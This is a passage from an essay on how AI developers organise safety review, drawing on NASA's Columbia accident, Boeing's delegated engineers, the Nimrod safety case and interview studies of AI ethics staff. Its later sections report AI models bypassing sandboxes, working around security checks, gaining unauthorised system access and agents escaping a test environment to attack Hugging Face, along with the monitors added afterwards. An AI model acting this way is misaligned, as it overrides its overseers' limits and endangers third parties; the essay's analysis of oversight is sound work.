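In most of these cases, the companies moved at least some of the staff elsewhere and said that the work would continue. The individual tasks may continue, since a specialist in biological risk can test models as well from a research team as from a central one. The comparison between teams is more likely to disappear, because it was never any one specialist's job. Whether anyone still makes that comparison is also the main question in a dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team in August 2026, when the company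 denied a report that it had disbanded the team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that neither side disputed that senior staff in separate fields now led the work. OpenAI said they all reported to its head of safety, so the comparison may have become her job.

### Borrowing engineers from product teams

A developer can also add safety staff quickly without hiring anyone. Anthropic began doing this in early April 2026 but did not publish the details until 31 August. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. The product teams stopped developing most new features in the meantime. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

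Anthropic's engineers had two advantages over a single engineer on rotation. Because whole teams moved together and feature work had largely stopped, nobody fell behind a colleague who had stayed on the product. The criteria also let them return to product work once they had finished the safety work, whereas an ordinary rotation ends on a set date whether or not the engineer has fixed anything.

However, the transfer supplied people to fix problems, not a review body. The engineers and security staff limited access to model weights, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters and retired old infrastructure. By Anthropic's own account, this work missed the tests that it and outside partners ran on its models, especially the partners' tests. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests, because someone had left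 internet access open in a partner's test environment. The extra engineers, about 150 of them, did not close this gap, which lay outside their assigned work. Finding it would have required someone, perhaps one person with time to spare, to ask whether the partner's tests met Anthropic's assumptions about them.

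## Do product teams tell the reviewers what they know?

Product teams often tell reviewers too little or too late, judging by interviews with AI ethics staff, though nobody seems to have measured how often. The earlier comparison of the two designs used invented figures, assuming that teams would disclose 90% of known hazards to a small role and 50% to a powerful office. Evidence from university laboratories suggests that the real gap could be narrower, because the same researchers treated two groups of safety staff very differently even though both groups had the same formal power.

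### Why a team might keep quiet

The engineer who sees the assistant mention a clinic in a draft hotel review may stay silent to protect her team's launch date, especially if the reviewers can block the launch. She may become more afraid to speak up as the launch approaches, because a problem raised early in the design might add only a few days of work, while one raised in the last week might stop the launch.

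She may also fear blame, for herself or for the colleague who wrote the feature. That fear probably depends less on the reviewers' power than on who reads the hazard log. A two-person review team that copies every entry to the head of products could frighten engineers more than a large office whose entries never reach the people who set engineers' pay.

Lawsuits give the team a reason to avoid writing things down, because each side in a case has to hand over relevant documents during legal discovery. If a user sued over a published medical secret, her lawyers could use a log entry in which the company accepted that hazard as evidence against it. The engineer might therefore mention the clinic in conversation but leave it out of her team's analysis. A coordinator can have that conversation, but without a written record, nobody can later compare the remark with another team's assumptions. A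 central office that makes every team fill in long forms creates more of the documents that worry the company's lawyers. The interview studies below offer little evidence on this motive, so its strength is hard to judge.

Finally, the engineer may not recognise the clinic as a hazard. In *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), AI ethics staff described models that nobody fully understood because the original developers had left. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023), a software engineer said that technical colleagues concentrated on a model's output and gave little thought to how it would affect real customers. Such a team can answer every question honestly and still not disclose the hazard, and neither a reviewer's gentle manner nor their authority is enough to change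 that. A large office has more specialists who might notice the hazard themselves if they look at the product, while two coordinators have to rely on asking good questions.

### What AI ethics staff learned, and when

The most direct evidence from AI companies comes from these two studies and an older one, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021).

| Study | Participants | Method | Date |
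|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people at 19 organisations, 21 of them in the US | Interviews, mostly of 60 to 90 minutes, and a separate conference workshop | Interviews in late 2019 |
| Deng and colleagues | 23 people at 17 companies, mostly large ones | 17 interviews and five workshops | Published in June 2023 |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 people in the US, at eight technology companies | Interviews of 30 to 60 minutes | February to July 2023 |

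All of this evidence, like the interviews by Ali and colleagues, predates OpenAI's and Anthropic's release rules and deals largely with fairness and other ethical questions. The researchers recruited people who already worked on such questions, partly through personal contacts and recommendations. The samples leave out product staff with no part in this work, who might say they had nothing to hide.

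Ethics staff often joined a project when it was nearly finished. One company brought in an applied scientist three months before a major launch with the instruction "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." Ahlawat and colleagues note that this company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Another participant said that the vast majority of product teams thought about responsible AI only at the very end. This participant had learned to propose fixes that a team could still make that late, and spent less time on better ones, such as collecting new data.

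Some ethics staff could not find out when products would launch. A product manager whose team tried to track planned launches said product teams sometimes kept release dates secret. Others lacked access to the product itself. One participant's team could not test the version that customers would use, so it wrote its own scripts to collect the system's output.

Not all of this was deliberate. Companies often neglect documentation and test tools, so a team may have no test interface to share. A review body should find out whether a team is withholding something or never had it, because a rule can make teams disclose launch dates, but someone has to assign an engineer to build a missing interface.

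Rakova and colleagues found more open reluctance. Most participants described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press, and many said that colleagues could treat responsible AI as a taboo subject. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical problems but had trouble communicating between that team and their own managers. "People weren't open for scrutinization," the data scientist said. Another participant shared screenshots of an algorithm's bad results with senior colleagues to win support.

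### Whether teams had to take part

Many of these ethics staff had no way to make a product team talk to them. In Rakova's sample, 14 of the 26 worked on their projects alone, and 11 did so as volunteers outside their official jobs. One of Ahlawat's participants was on a team that had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, and had to look for product teams that would work with it.

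The teams that agreed often included someone with a personal interest in ethics or fairness. A reviewer who relies on volunteers will therefore probably miss the teams with the most to hide.

Some companies began with an optional review and made it compulsory once senior leaders supported it. One participant recalled "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to come while the review was optional. Companies with more mature arrangements had several checkpoints, named approvers and required documents. Participants said senior leaders there read the documents closely enough to question whether a team had picked only its best data. A compulsory form can produce useful disclosure, but only if someone reads the answers sceptically.

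A data scientist in Deng's study found an easier way to get teams to answer. The company had repeatedly refused to adopt a checklist for racial bias, but every product team already had to complete the privacy team's ten-question form before launch. The data scientist's team added its fairness questions to that form. Nobody needed persuading to fill it in, and people from other teams began to ask how they could work on fairness.

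Four of Deng's participants described such tactics, and all those who used privacy procedures worked at companies with more than 25,000 employees. Deng and colleagues did not check whether teams answered truthfully. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last without more support from senior leaders. A coordinator could still copy the arrangement quickly by adding two questions about other teams' products to a form already required for launch.

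### What the ethics staff gave up to be heard

To get a team's attention, people usually had to describe a problem in terms the team already cared about. One product manager in Deng's study scored models from 1 to 10, because engineers dislike low scores. Another said that numbers made it much easier to talk to data scientists but lost many of the nuances of fairness.

Participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* presented their concerns as legal risks, as defects in the product or as answers to a public crisis. The legal argument worked best. One participant said that a single lawyer calling something a regulatory requirement would override any amount of disagreement among executives. Concerns that fitted none of these descriptions usually led to no change. A product manager who worked on fairness saw "virtually no way" to get a fix made if it hurt the product and the company faced no immediate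 legal risk.

Some staff bargained over what to restrict. Before the release of a generative AI product, one ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it saw the ability to handle them as a selling point, but it accepted more cautious settings elsewhere.

Other reviewers asked for less than they wanted because they expected a refusal. This may be the worst concession for a review body, since the reviewers are now withholding information too. A product team can't respond to a worry it never hears, and an executive who reads the hazard log will think the two sides agree. Reviewers should record the fix they think the hazard needs, even if they settle for less.

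### Safety staff who carried out the waste

*To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) offers better evidence on how to win cooperation. It compares two groups of specialists at Eastern University, where the coordinators traced chemicals down the drains. Biosafety officers oversaw viruses, toxins and other biological material, and health physicists oversaw radioactive material. The groups had similar qualifications and the same formal mandate. Huising collected data over two years and compared the groups across 71 laboratories that used both kinds of material, so both groups dealt with the same researchers.

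The biosafety officers kept the expert work, left the waste to contractors and the laboratories, and usually visited once a year. The health physicists did the same expert work, but they also collected waste, delivered supplies and checked for contamination at least once every two weeks. The most senior of them climbed into a vent room to change filthy filters because an outside contractor would have taken several days. The health physicists also lent their own laboratory to a demanding professor during building work and moved his refrigerators. He later gave one of them information about the faculty and its departments that the health physicist called invaluable.

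Of the 13 complaints researchers raised about the biosafety officers, 11 reached managers, but none of the seven about the health physicists did. For example, both groups required researchers to keep laboratory doors closed, which everyone hated. The health physicists listened to the grumbling, sympathised and came back to check the doors. The biosafety officers didn't hear it, so it went to managers, who learned that no regulation required the rule, and the university dropped the rule. Managers also took over some of the biosafety officers' other work and gave one of their jobs, disposing of needles and broken glass, to the health physicists.

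Dirty work can also reveal what people have failed to disclose. A junior biosafety officer said that waste contractors sometimes found biological waste outside laboratories that had never produced it before, which was how he had discovered several laboratories that were new to working with pathogens. A senior colleague saw no need to find them this way, because laboratories had to register such work anyway. An AI reviewer who waits for the official form makes the same mistake of relying on teams to report their own work. If she helps the posting team set up its tests, she will see for herself which version of the model it is testing.

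The two groups had the same formal power, so it can't explain the difference between them. This is a problem for the argument that reviewers have to choose between authority and candour. However, Huising studied two groups at one university and counted complaints, not accidents or hidden hazards. The health physicists may also have kept complaints down partly by keeping problems quiet. One of them explained that if you fix what you find, "No one complains, there is no record". Other laboratories can't learn from a problem that isn't recorded, so a reviewer who helps a team to fix a hazard should still put it in the hazard log.

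Regular visits also take time. If each of the eight product teams in the earlier staffing example got two half-day visits a month, the reviewers' monthly workload would rise by eight person-days to 47. Three reviewers have 45 person-days available and four have 60, so a fourth reviewer would provide enough time for the visits and also shorten the queue.

### Boeing's delegated engineers

Reviewers who work closely with builders may come to depend on them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees carry out some of its regulatory checks, under an arrangement called an Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing's delegated staff had close contact with the work and a regulator's authority, but Boeing paid their salaries. They could make decisions against the company's interests, according to CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included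 safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024).

According to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024), Congress ordered a review of these arrangements in a 2020 law, after two fatal crashes of Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners. The expert panel's report came out on 26 February 2024. The panel had read more than 4,000 pages of documents, used seven surveys and held over 250 interviews and meetings with Boeing employees at six sites, according to NTD's *FAA Expert Panel Finds Boeing Safety Culture ‘Inadequate and Confusing’*.

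Some delegated staff told the panel that Boeing managers treated them differently and sometimes reassigned them. Boeing had made some changes to deter retaliation, but the panel concluded that the structure "still allows opportunities for retaliation to occur", including through decisions about salary. The unit was also losing experienced people. Interviewees, including delegated staff, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems protected people who spoke up.

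The panel also found that repeated changes to Boeing's safety training and procedures had left employees confused, Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press. An AI developer that reorganises its safety teams every few months could easily have the same problem. An engineer who is willing to report a hazard may send the report to a team that no longer exists.

The panel gathered far more evidence than the AI interview studies did, and it established that some reviewers worried about their own managers despite a regulator's authority. At an AI developer, a frightened reviewer may not pass on a hazard that an engineer discloses. Much of the panel's evidence concerns what employees believed, however, and it does not show how many hazards people kept to themselves or that retaliation caused the crashes.

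In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations. Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The agency said it and Boeing were addressing them and that it was tracking the completion of each one. Completing the recommendations may not make people feel safe to speak. Boeing could test whether it has by putting the panel's survey questions to its staff again.

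### Protected reporting

Rakova and colleagues presented early findings at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups then discussed what would help. Some recommended protecting whistleblowers and letting people at many levels veto a system. Groups also pointed out that the remedies depend on one another, since employees won't speak candidly at an open meeting without protection afterwards. The suggestions came from people who had chosen to attend, and nobody tested them.

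Boeing's experience suggests that protection should cover pay and assignments as well as dismissal. Someone outside the product teams could compare the ratings, pay rises and projects of people who reported hazards with those of similar colleagues for two years after the report. There would be too few cases to prove much, but a pattern would justify talking to the manager. Anonymity offers less protection than it seems to, because only two or three people on the posting team may have seen the clinic.

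The reporting channel should also accept bad news that doesn't involve a suspected breach. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns covers suspected breaches of its framework, but the engineer who saw the clinic has no breach to report.

### Separating help from judgement

A developer could have one reviewer help the posting team and another decide whether to recommend a delay. The health physicists did both jobs, so the separation isn't always necessary. But product teams will probably need more reassurance than the researchers did, because the researchers could correct a misplaced needle the same day and few risked losing months of work by admitting to it.

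The helper has to pass on some of what she learns, or the company will never hear about the hazard, but if she passes on everything at once, the team will treat her as an inspector. She could tell the team at the start that she will log any hazard she learns about if the team hasn't logged it within five working days. This would give the team a chance to report the problem itself and propose a fix. Anything already harming users would be logged the same day.

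Separating the jobs is harder for a small team than for a large office. A team of two can do it only by giving each person one job, and the separation breaks down when either is away.

### Penalties for concealment

Bad news should cost a team as little as possible, and hiding it should cost more. Suppose that disclosing a hazard costs a team D days of delay. If the team hides it, the chance of discovery is p, and discovery brings a penalty as unwelcome as F days of delay. A team that cared only about its schedule would disclose the hazard when

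F > D / p

The figures below are invented.

| Delay from disclosing | Chance of discovery | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10% | More than 100 days |
| 10 days | 25% | More than 40 days |
| 2 days | 10% | More than 20 days |
| 2 days | 25% | More than 8 days |

No company is likely to impose a penalty worth 100 days of delay, so it can't rely on punishment where a fix is slow and discovery unlikely. An office that can read every test log raises the chance of discovery, but a long queue at its gate also raises the cost of disclosing. A small role has the opposite problem. Lending the team an engineer, so that the fix takes two days and not ten, lowers the necessary penalty as much as making discovery five times as likely. (Most engineers also care whether their product hurts people, so many will speak up for less than the formula requires.)

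Silence alone proves little, so the company should punish acts that leave evidence, such as altering a test result, leaving out a test the team ran, or telling an engineer not to report what she saw. It should not punish teams for honest analyses that turn out to be wrong, because teams would then say as little as possible in their analyses.

The same rule should apply to legal advice. The company's lawyers can help a team word a log entry accurately and without speculation, but leaving the hazard out is concealment, no matter who tells the team to do it.

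## What happens to safety analysis under each design?

A safety analysis can be poor even when the product team tells the reviewers everything it knows. The earlier calculation used the same invented probability of sound analysis of a disclosed hazard for both designs, but the real probabilities may differ. Accident investigators have studied how an organisation's structure affects its analysis, and one of their fullest accounts concerns NASA, which lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

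### Five tests of a sound analysis

A sound safety analysis passes five tests, which the hotel review can illustrate.

1. It comes early enough to change the design. The posting team can add an approval screen cheaply while it is still planning the feature, but not in the week before launch.
2. Competent people do it. Someone has to understand how the memory feature retrieves facts, and someone has to see that a clinic's name can reveal an illness.
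3. The analysts are free to reach an unwelcome answer. They can call the feature unsafe without losing pay, work or access to the team.
4. It covers hazards between teams. The analysts examine memory, posting and the new model together.
5. The analysts revise it when facts change. An analysis of the old model does not hold for the new one.

*Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) sets out safety requirements for NASA that include counterparts to all five. The requirements are engineers' judgements about what good analysis needs and don't include a measure of how much each one reduces accidents.

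The table shows how each design would probably do on the tests, judging from its powers and staffing.

| Test | Small coordinating role | Powerful central office |
|---|---|---|
| Early | May hear about plans early, but cannot make a team wait for the analysis | Can demand an early analysis, but its own queue may delay it |
| Competent | Borrows experts from product teams | Employs specialists, who may know little about each product |
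| Free | Has no launch decision to defend, but needs the teams' goodwill | Can resist product managers if they don't control its pay or budget |
| Between teams | Comparison is its main job, though it has few people to do it | Has enough people, but may divide them by speciality |
| Revised | Hears about changes only if teams mention them | Can require a new review, but may treat an approved analysis as finished |

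### The foam strike on Columbia

In January 2003, 81.7 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank, hit the left wing and breached the wing's heat protection. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air came through the breach and melted the wing's structure. Columbia broke up 16 minutes before its planned landing, and all seven crew members died.

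After launch videos showed foam hitting the space shuttle Columbia in a way nobody had seen before, a Debris Assessment Team analysed the possible damage while the shuttle was in orbit. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the team was well led and had the right expertise, but its instructions were vague and it had little direct contact with the mission's managers. The managers refused to authorise pictures of the shuttle in orbit because they thought nobody needed them.

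Long before any analysis began, the managers had decided that the foam strike was a maintenance problem that NASA could repair after landing. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and each safe landing had made the next strike seem more ordinary. Managers told one another to wait for the analysis but expected it to find no danger. They were also convinced, without having studied the question, that they could do nothing for a damaged shuttle, so a worrying answer would have seemed useless to them.

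The Debris Assessment Team therefore had to argue that there was a danger without the images that might have shown it. AI reviewers would face the same problem if a product team promised to delay its launch if they proved harm, but would not let them run the model. A coordinating role could escalate the refusal, and a central safety office could block the launch until the team gave reviewers access. Neither would help much if the executive above them had also decided in advance that there was nothing to find.

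### Safety staff who depended on the programme

NASA had plenty of formal safety powers before the accident. Its officials told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The headquarters safety office, which NASA created after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, also signed the certificate stating that a shuttle was ready to fly.

NASA's shuttle programme decided how much safety work to buy from the agency's centres, where many of the safety staff worked, so the people under review controlled their reviewers' funding. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, objected to this in 1990, but NASA had not changed it by 2003.

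Safety staff also could not do their own detailed analyses. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they could either approve the programme's engineering work without a real check or argue in meetings against people who almost always had more information. One division chief at Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and headquarters on safety. Before each launch, he was supposed to give an independent assessment that covered his own activities. The manager responsible for the shuttle's overall safety had a safety staff of one.

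The headquarters office therefore had more formal power than a coordinating role, but it could not find out enough to know when to withhold approval. Two coordinators at an AI developer would have the same problem with any hazard outside their expertise, and they would also lack the power to withhold approval. A central office could avoid this problem only if it had its own test engineers and a budget that product managers could not cut.

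NASA had been warned several times that its safety oversight needed to be independent. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made the agency set up separate safety offices, but the programmes they checked still funded them. After Challenger, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA, and NASA created the office without that authority. In 2002 a task force suggested that an independent safety function hold one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the other two. The board thought this plan imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt launch preparations.

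### Hazards between parts of the shuttle

NASA's main space shuttle contractor delegated hazard analysis to Boeing. By 2001 NASA no longer required Boeing to analyse the shuttle as a whole, so Boeing studied each subsystem separately. NASA kept a list of 5,396 hazards, but nobody in the programme's management was responsible for assessing how the risks combined across subsystems.

Such a list can miss a hazard like foam, which was part of the shuttle's fuel tank but endangered its wing. The programme had an office for integrating the work, but managers in the shuttle vehicle office ranked above it and did not take an active part in its control board.

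This is the same problem as in the hotel review. Someone had to compare the tank engineers' assumptions with the wing engineers', and a longer list of hazards would not have done that. The coordinators at Eastern University did similar work on laboratory drains with almost no formal power, so the NASA case is better evidence for making someone responsible for the comparison than for giving that person a large staff. It also suggests that other offices must be required to respond to that person, because the more senior vehicle managers were able to leave the integration office out of their work.

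### The recommendation for an independent authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical engineering authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. The board also wanted an independent safety organisation with direct authority over safety oversight at every level. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member quoted by the aviation journalist Warwick.

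The new authority would set requirements, so it could influence a design long before a launch. The safety staff who signed the launch certificate became involved much later, when refusing to sign would have been most expensive.

The board modelled its advice partly on the US Navy's programmes for nuclear propulsion and submarine safety. In both, the people who own the technical requirements have funding and authority independent of the managers who have to meet budgets and deadlines. A manager who wants to adjust a submarine safety requirement needs approval from its owner and from a separate organisation that checks compliance.

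Some of the nuclear programme's other habits would be easy for an AI developer to adopt. The programme records the reason for every technical requirement, which makes an analysis easier to revise when that reason no longer applies. Its leaders also stress that when nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers have to examine it critically themselves. The Navy's director of nuclear propulsion serves for at least eight years, which would be harder for an AI developer to commit to.

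The Navy had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board also looked at the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks whether US Air Force rockets are ready for launch. These rockets had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The board credited the corporation's work with significantly reducing engineering errors. But the two groups of rockets may also have differed in age, design and budget, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap came from independent checking.

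The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on more than 30,000 documents and 200 formal interviews. It gave NASA's history and culture as much weight as the foam strike in explaining the accident. Its findings are strong evidence that NASA's organisation weakened its safety analysis, but they cover only one agency and were made after an accident, when warnings are easier to recognise.

### What NASA adopted and then altered

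The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that people inside NASA would resist the changes it recommended. NASA did create an Independent Technical Authority, under a plan from March 2005. Senior engineers, called technical warrant holders, were to approve the technical requirements for each system and any changes to them. They had their own budgets and managers. Engineers still working on the projects, known as "trusted agents", supplied them with information.

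NASA flew the shuttle again in July 2005. An independent task group judged that the agency had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before that flight, according to BTW Media. Better oversight had not yet solved the engineering problem, however. The shuttle shed another large piece of foam, from a different part of the tank, and NASA paused flights again to redesign it.

The authority soon changed too. By the summer of 2006, three years after the loss of Columbia, NASA seems to have relied on chief engineers assigned to its programmes and projects and on technical leads at its centres. Dulac and colleagues reported that people developing NASA's next spacecraft were resisting the authority as first designed. The reform was meant to secure independence, but the NASA staff they asked disagreed about who should protect the financial and managerial independence of the chief engineers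 and technical leads.

### A simulation of the authority

NASA's chief engineer had asked a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, to study the plan's weaknesses. Their study, *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority*, appeared in June 2005. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) explains their method.

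The analysis began with four ways the authority could fail: it could approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, take too long, or make good decisions that had no effect. Applying these to each part of NASA involved in safety decisions produced a list of 250 risks. About three-quarters of them matched variables in a computer model of the shuttle programme.

The model used system dynamics, a method for calculating how quantities change when they affect one another. In a simple example from the group's later report, one person in a population of 100 knows a piece of news. In each period, the number of people who learn it is:

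(people who know × people who don't know) / 100

At first, about one person learns the news in each period. The rate rises to 25 people per period when half the population knows, then falls as fewer people are left to tell. The shuttle model followed the same principle with hundreds of variables, including launch pressure, staff experience and the authority's credibility. Some variables reinforced one another. For example, an authority with a good reputation attracted respected engineers, who made it more effective and improved its reputation further.

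The group built the model in nine parts and tested each separately before connecting them. The parts covered:

- risk
- money and staff time for safety
- safety skills and staffing
- the ageing of the shuttles
- the launch rate
- the quality of safety work
- learning from incidents
- managers' sense of success
- the new authority

The group drew on interviews, accident reports, books and Leveson's long experience with NASA. They then ran the model 200 times, each time randomly raising or lowering the inputs that described the authority by up to 30%. Each run covered 1,000 months, or about 83 years.

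In more than 75% of the runs, the authority quickly became effective, then its effectiveness declined slowly and levelled off, and risk stayed low for a long time. The decline happened because, as successful flights continued, managers saw safety as a solved problem and moved resources elsewhere, which lowered the quality of the analyses.

In the remaining runs, the authority rose quickly and then collapsed. Various combinations of inputs led to this, such as too few resources and too little power over operational decisions. Serious accidents became frequent, and the simulated NASA responded by giving safety more resources, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to make much difference. Its overworked staff issued many waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying.

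The 75% figure depends on the starting values and equations that the group chose, so it isn't the chance that a real safety office will survive. A less generous starting budget might have produced more collapses. Dulac and colleagues advise users to look for patterns in how such models behave rather than focus on exact numbers.

The simulated authority depended heavily on analyses by safety staff outside it. This matters for both designs because the authority's own power could not guarantee good information. The trusted agents also worked for the projects, where budgets and deadlines could influence them. A powerful office at an AI developer would have the same weakness if it relied on liaisons whose product managers set their workload and pay.

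In the model, the number of problems under investigation was an earlier warning sign than the number of waivers, which piled up only when risk was already rising fast. The authority's staff cut corners when they had too many investigations, and the group thought that spreading technical decisions among more people might help. The group also suggested checking whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers. An AI developer could easily track open investigations and applications for reviewer posts under any of the designs.

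The group later tested the effect of power more directly in a model of NASA's spacecraft development, built with help from 44 NASA employees. Giving safety staff high influence improved safety considerably and made costs and delays slightly worse. Giving safety work higher priority reduced costs, because good early analyses left engineers with less to redo. Enforcing deadlines aggressively changed the completion time by less than 2% and harmed safety a lot.

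These results favour a powerful office, but the model's assumptions partly build in that conclusion. The group had to assign numbers to safety staff's power, status and credibility, and admitted that it might not fully understand their influence. The simulation works out the consequences of what experienced people believe about NASA, and those beliefs may be right. It did not compare a powerful office with a well-run coordinating role.

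### The Nimrod safety case

An organisation can have a formal safety case and an independent adviser and still miss a fatal hazard. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes for the British government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

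BAE Systems, which manufactured the Nimrod, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for it had prepared a safety case between 2001 and 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the safety case contained many errors and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case largely as paperwork. BAE Systems presented its part as complete even though it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

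A committee had found a similar bias at NASA in 1988. The agency's engineers had to explain why they could accept each hazard on their critical list, and to the committee these explanations seemed designed to prove that the shuttle was safe, sometimes despite significant evidence that it wasn't.

A central safety office at an AI developer could easily encourage the same bias. If it requires a safety case before every launch, a product team's real task becomes getting the document approved. A coordinating role creates less of this pressure because its approval isn't needed, though teams can still treat its template as a formality. Haddon-Cave recommended safety cases that were short, easy to understand and written by the organisation's own staff. Either kind of review body could ask each team what evidence would make it abandon its launch, then check whether anyone had looked for it.

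### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives the clearest public example of an AI developer revising its safety analysis. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work on difficult problems for long periods without help, and the model behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught.

In one case, staff told the model to post its results only inside the company, but it bypassed its sandbox restrictions and published them on a public website. In another, it tried to get other systems' private answers to a problem and deliberately worked around a security check. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met obstacles like these.

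OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, because its models had been forgetting them as tasks went on. It also added a monitor that examined whole sequences of actions, since each action could look acceptable by itself, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model was doing. When OpenAI recreated some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be low in severity and restored limited access.

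OpenAI's first analysis failed the fifth test because it relied on evaluations for models that worked over shorter periods. The company passed after it saw the model in use and changed its analysis. The company was also early by one standard, since the model was not yet available to customers, although the results it published had already reached outsiders.

OpenAI does not explain who decided to pause access or whether its review committee took part, so the episode doesn't show which design works better. A powerful office could have insisted on longer tests before anyone used the model. A coordinator could have asked testers how long their tests ran and users how long they planned to leave the model running, and noticed the difference. But neither could have tested for every failure, so being able to watch the model in limited use and then withdraw it mattered as much as the original analysis.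 OpenAI's later safety reviews between stages of development give it more chances to stop.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's complaint

On 21 July 2026, a day after publishing that account, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls, better-isolated test environments and more money to stop such behaviour quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

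California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and calls the attack a predictable result of the company's culture. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

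The court has not ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals, and that it would continue to work with the attorney general's office.

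If the allegation that earlier signs were "ignored or missed" is true, OpenAI's analysis of the test environment failed because nobody revised it when the facts changed. The remedy depends on which of the two happened. If staff saw the signs and continued because of a deadline, the reviewers needed more power or independence. If nobody recognised the signs, the reviewers needed better monitoring, more expertise or more time.

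### Organisation or technique?

The public evidence does not show that OpenAI's organisation, rather than its technology, caused the Hugging Face attack. The agents got out through weaknesses in a technical system, and they were more persistent than the safeguards were designed to handle. Other developers, including Anthropic, have had similar trouble. This supports OpenAI's claim that the problem is common, but several companies could share the same organisational faults.

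OpenAI had restored access to its long-running model several weeks before 20 July, so it already knew by then that one of its models had looked for ways out of a sandbox. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, during a test of experimental models. In its account of the sandbox problem, OpenAI doesn't explain whether the people running that test had heard about the problem or checked their own sandbox as a result.

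If the team running the test had not heard about earlier incidents on other teams, poor coordination was partly to blame, and a small review body that compared incidents across teams might have prevented the failure. If the team had heard and managers had decided to run the test anyway, that body could only have taken the dispute to someone more senior, whereas an office with veto power could have blocked the test. If the team had strengthened the sandbox and the agents still escaped, the failure would have had more to do with the limits of the available techniques than with either design.

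## When is formal power worth its cost, and can the two designs be combined?

Banks are a good place to study the effects of a strong risk function because they publish their losses and many details about their senior staff. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) collected data by hand on how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies organised risk management. They used it to build a Risk Management Index of the strength and independence of each company's risk function, based on factors such as whether the bank had a chief risk officer and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored highly in 2006, just before the financial crisis, had less exposure to private mortgage-backed securities, the bundles of home loans at the centre of the crisis. They also traded less in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends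 on other assets.

In another 2010 version of the work, which followed banks from 2000 to 2008, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with higher scores took less risk overall, after allowing for size, profitability, corporate governance and how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance. They also used fixed effects, a statistical method that compares each bank mainly with itself in other years, so the result can't come just from some banks having always been cautious.

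The 2012 version extends the period to 1995–2010. Ellul and Yerramilli report that a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk later (smaller losses in the worst periods) and a higher return on assets. Banks with high scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it.

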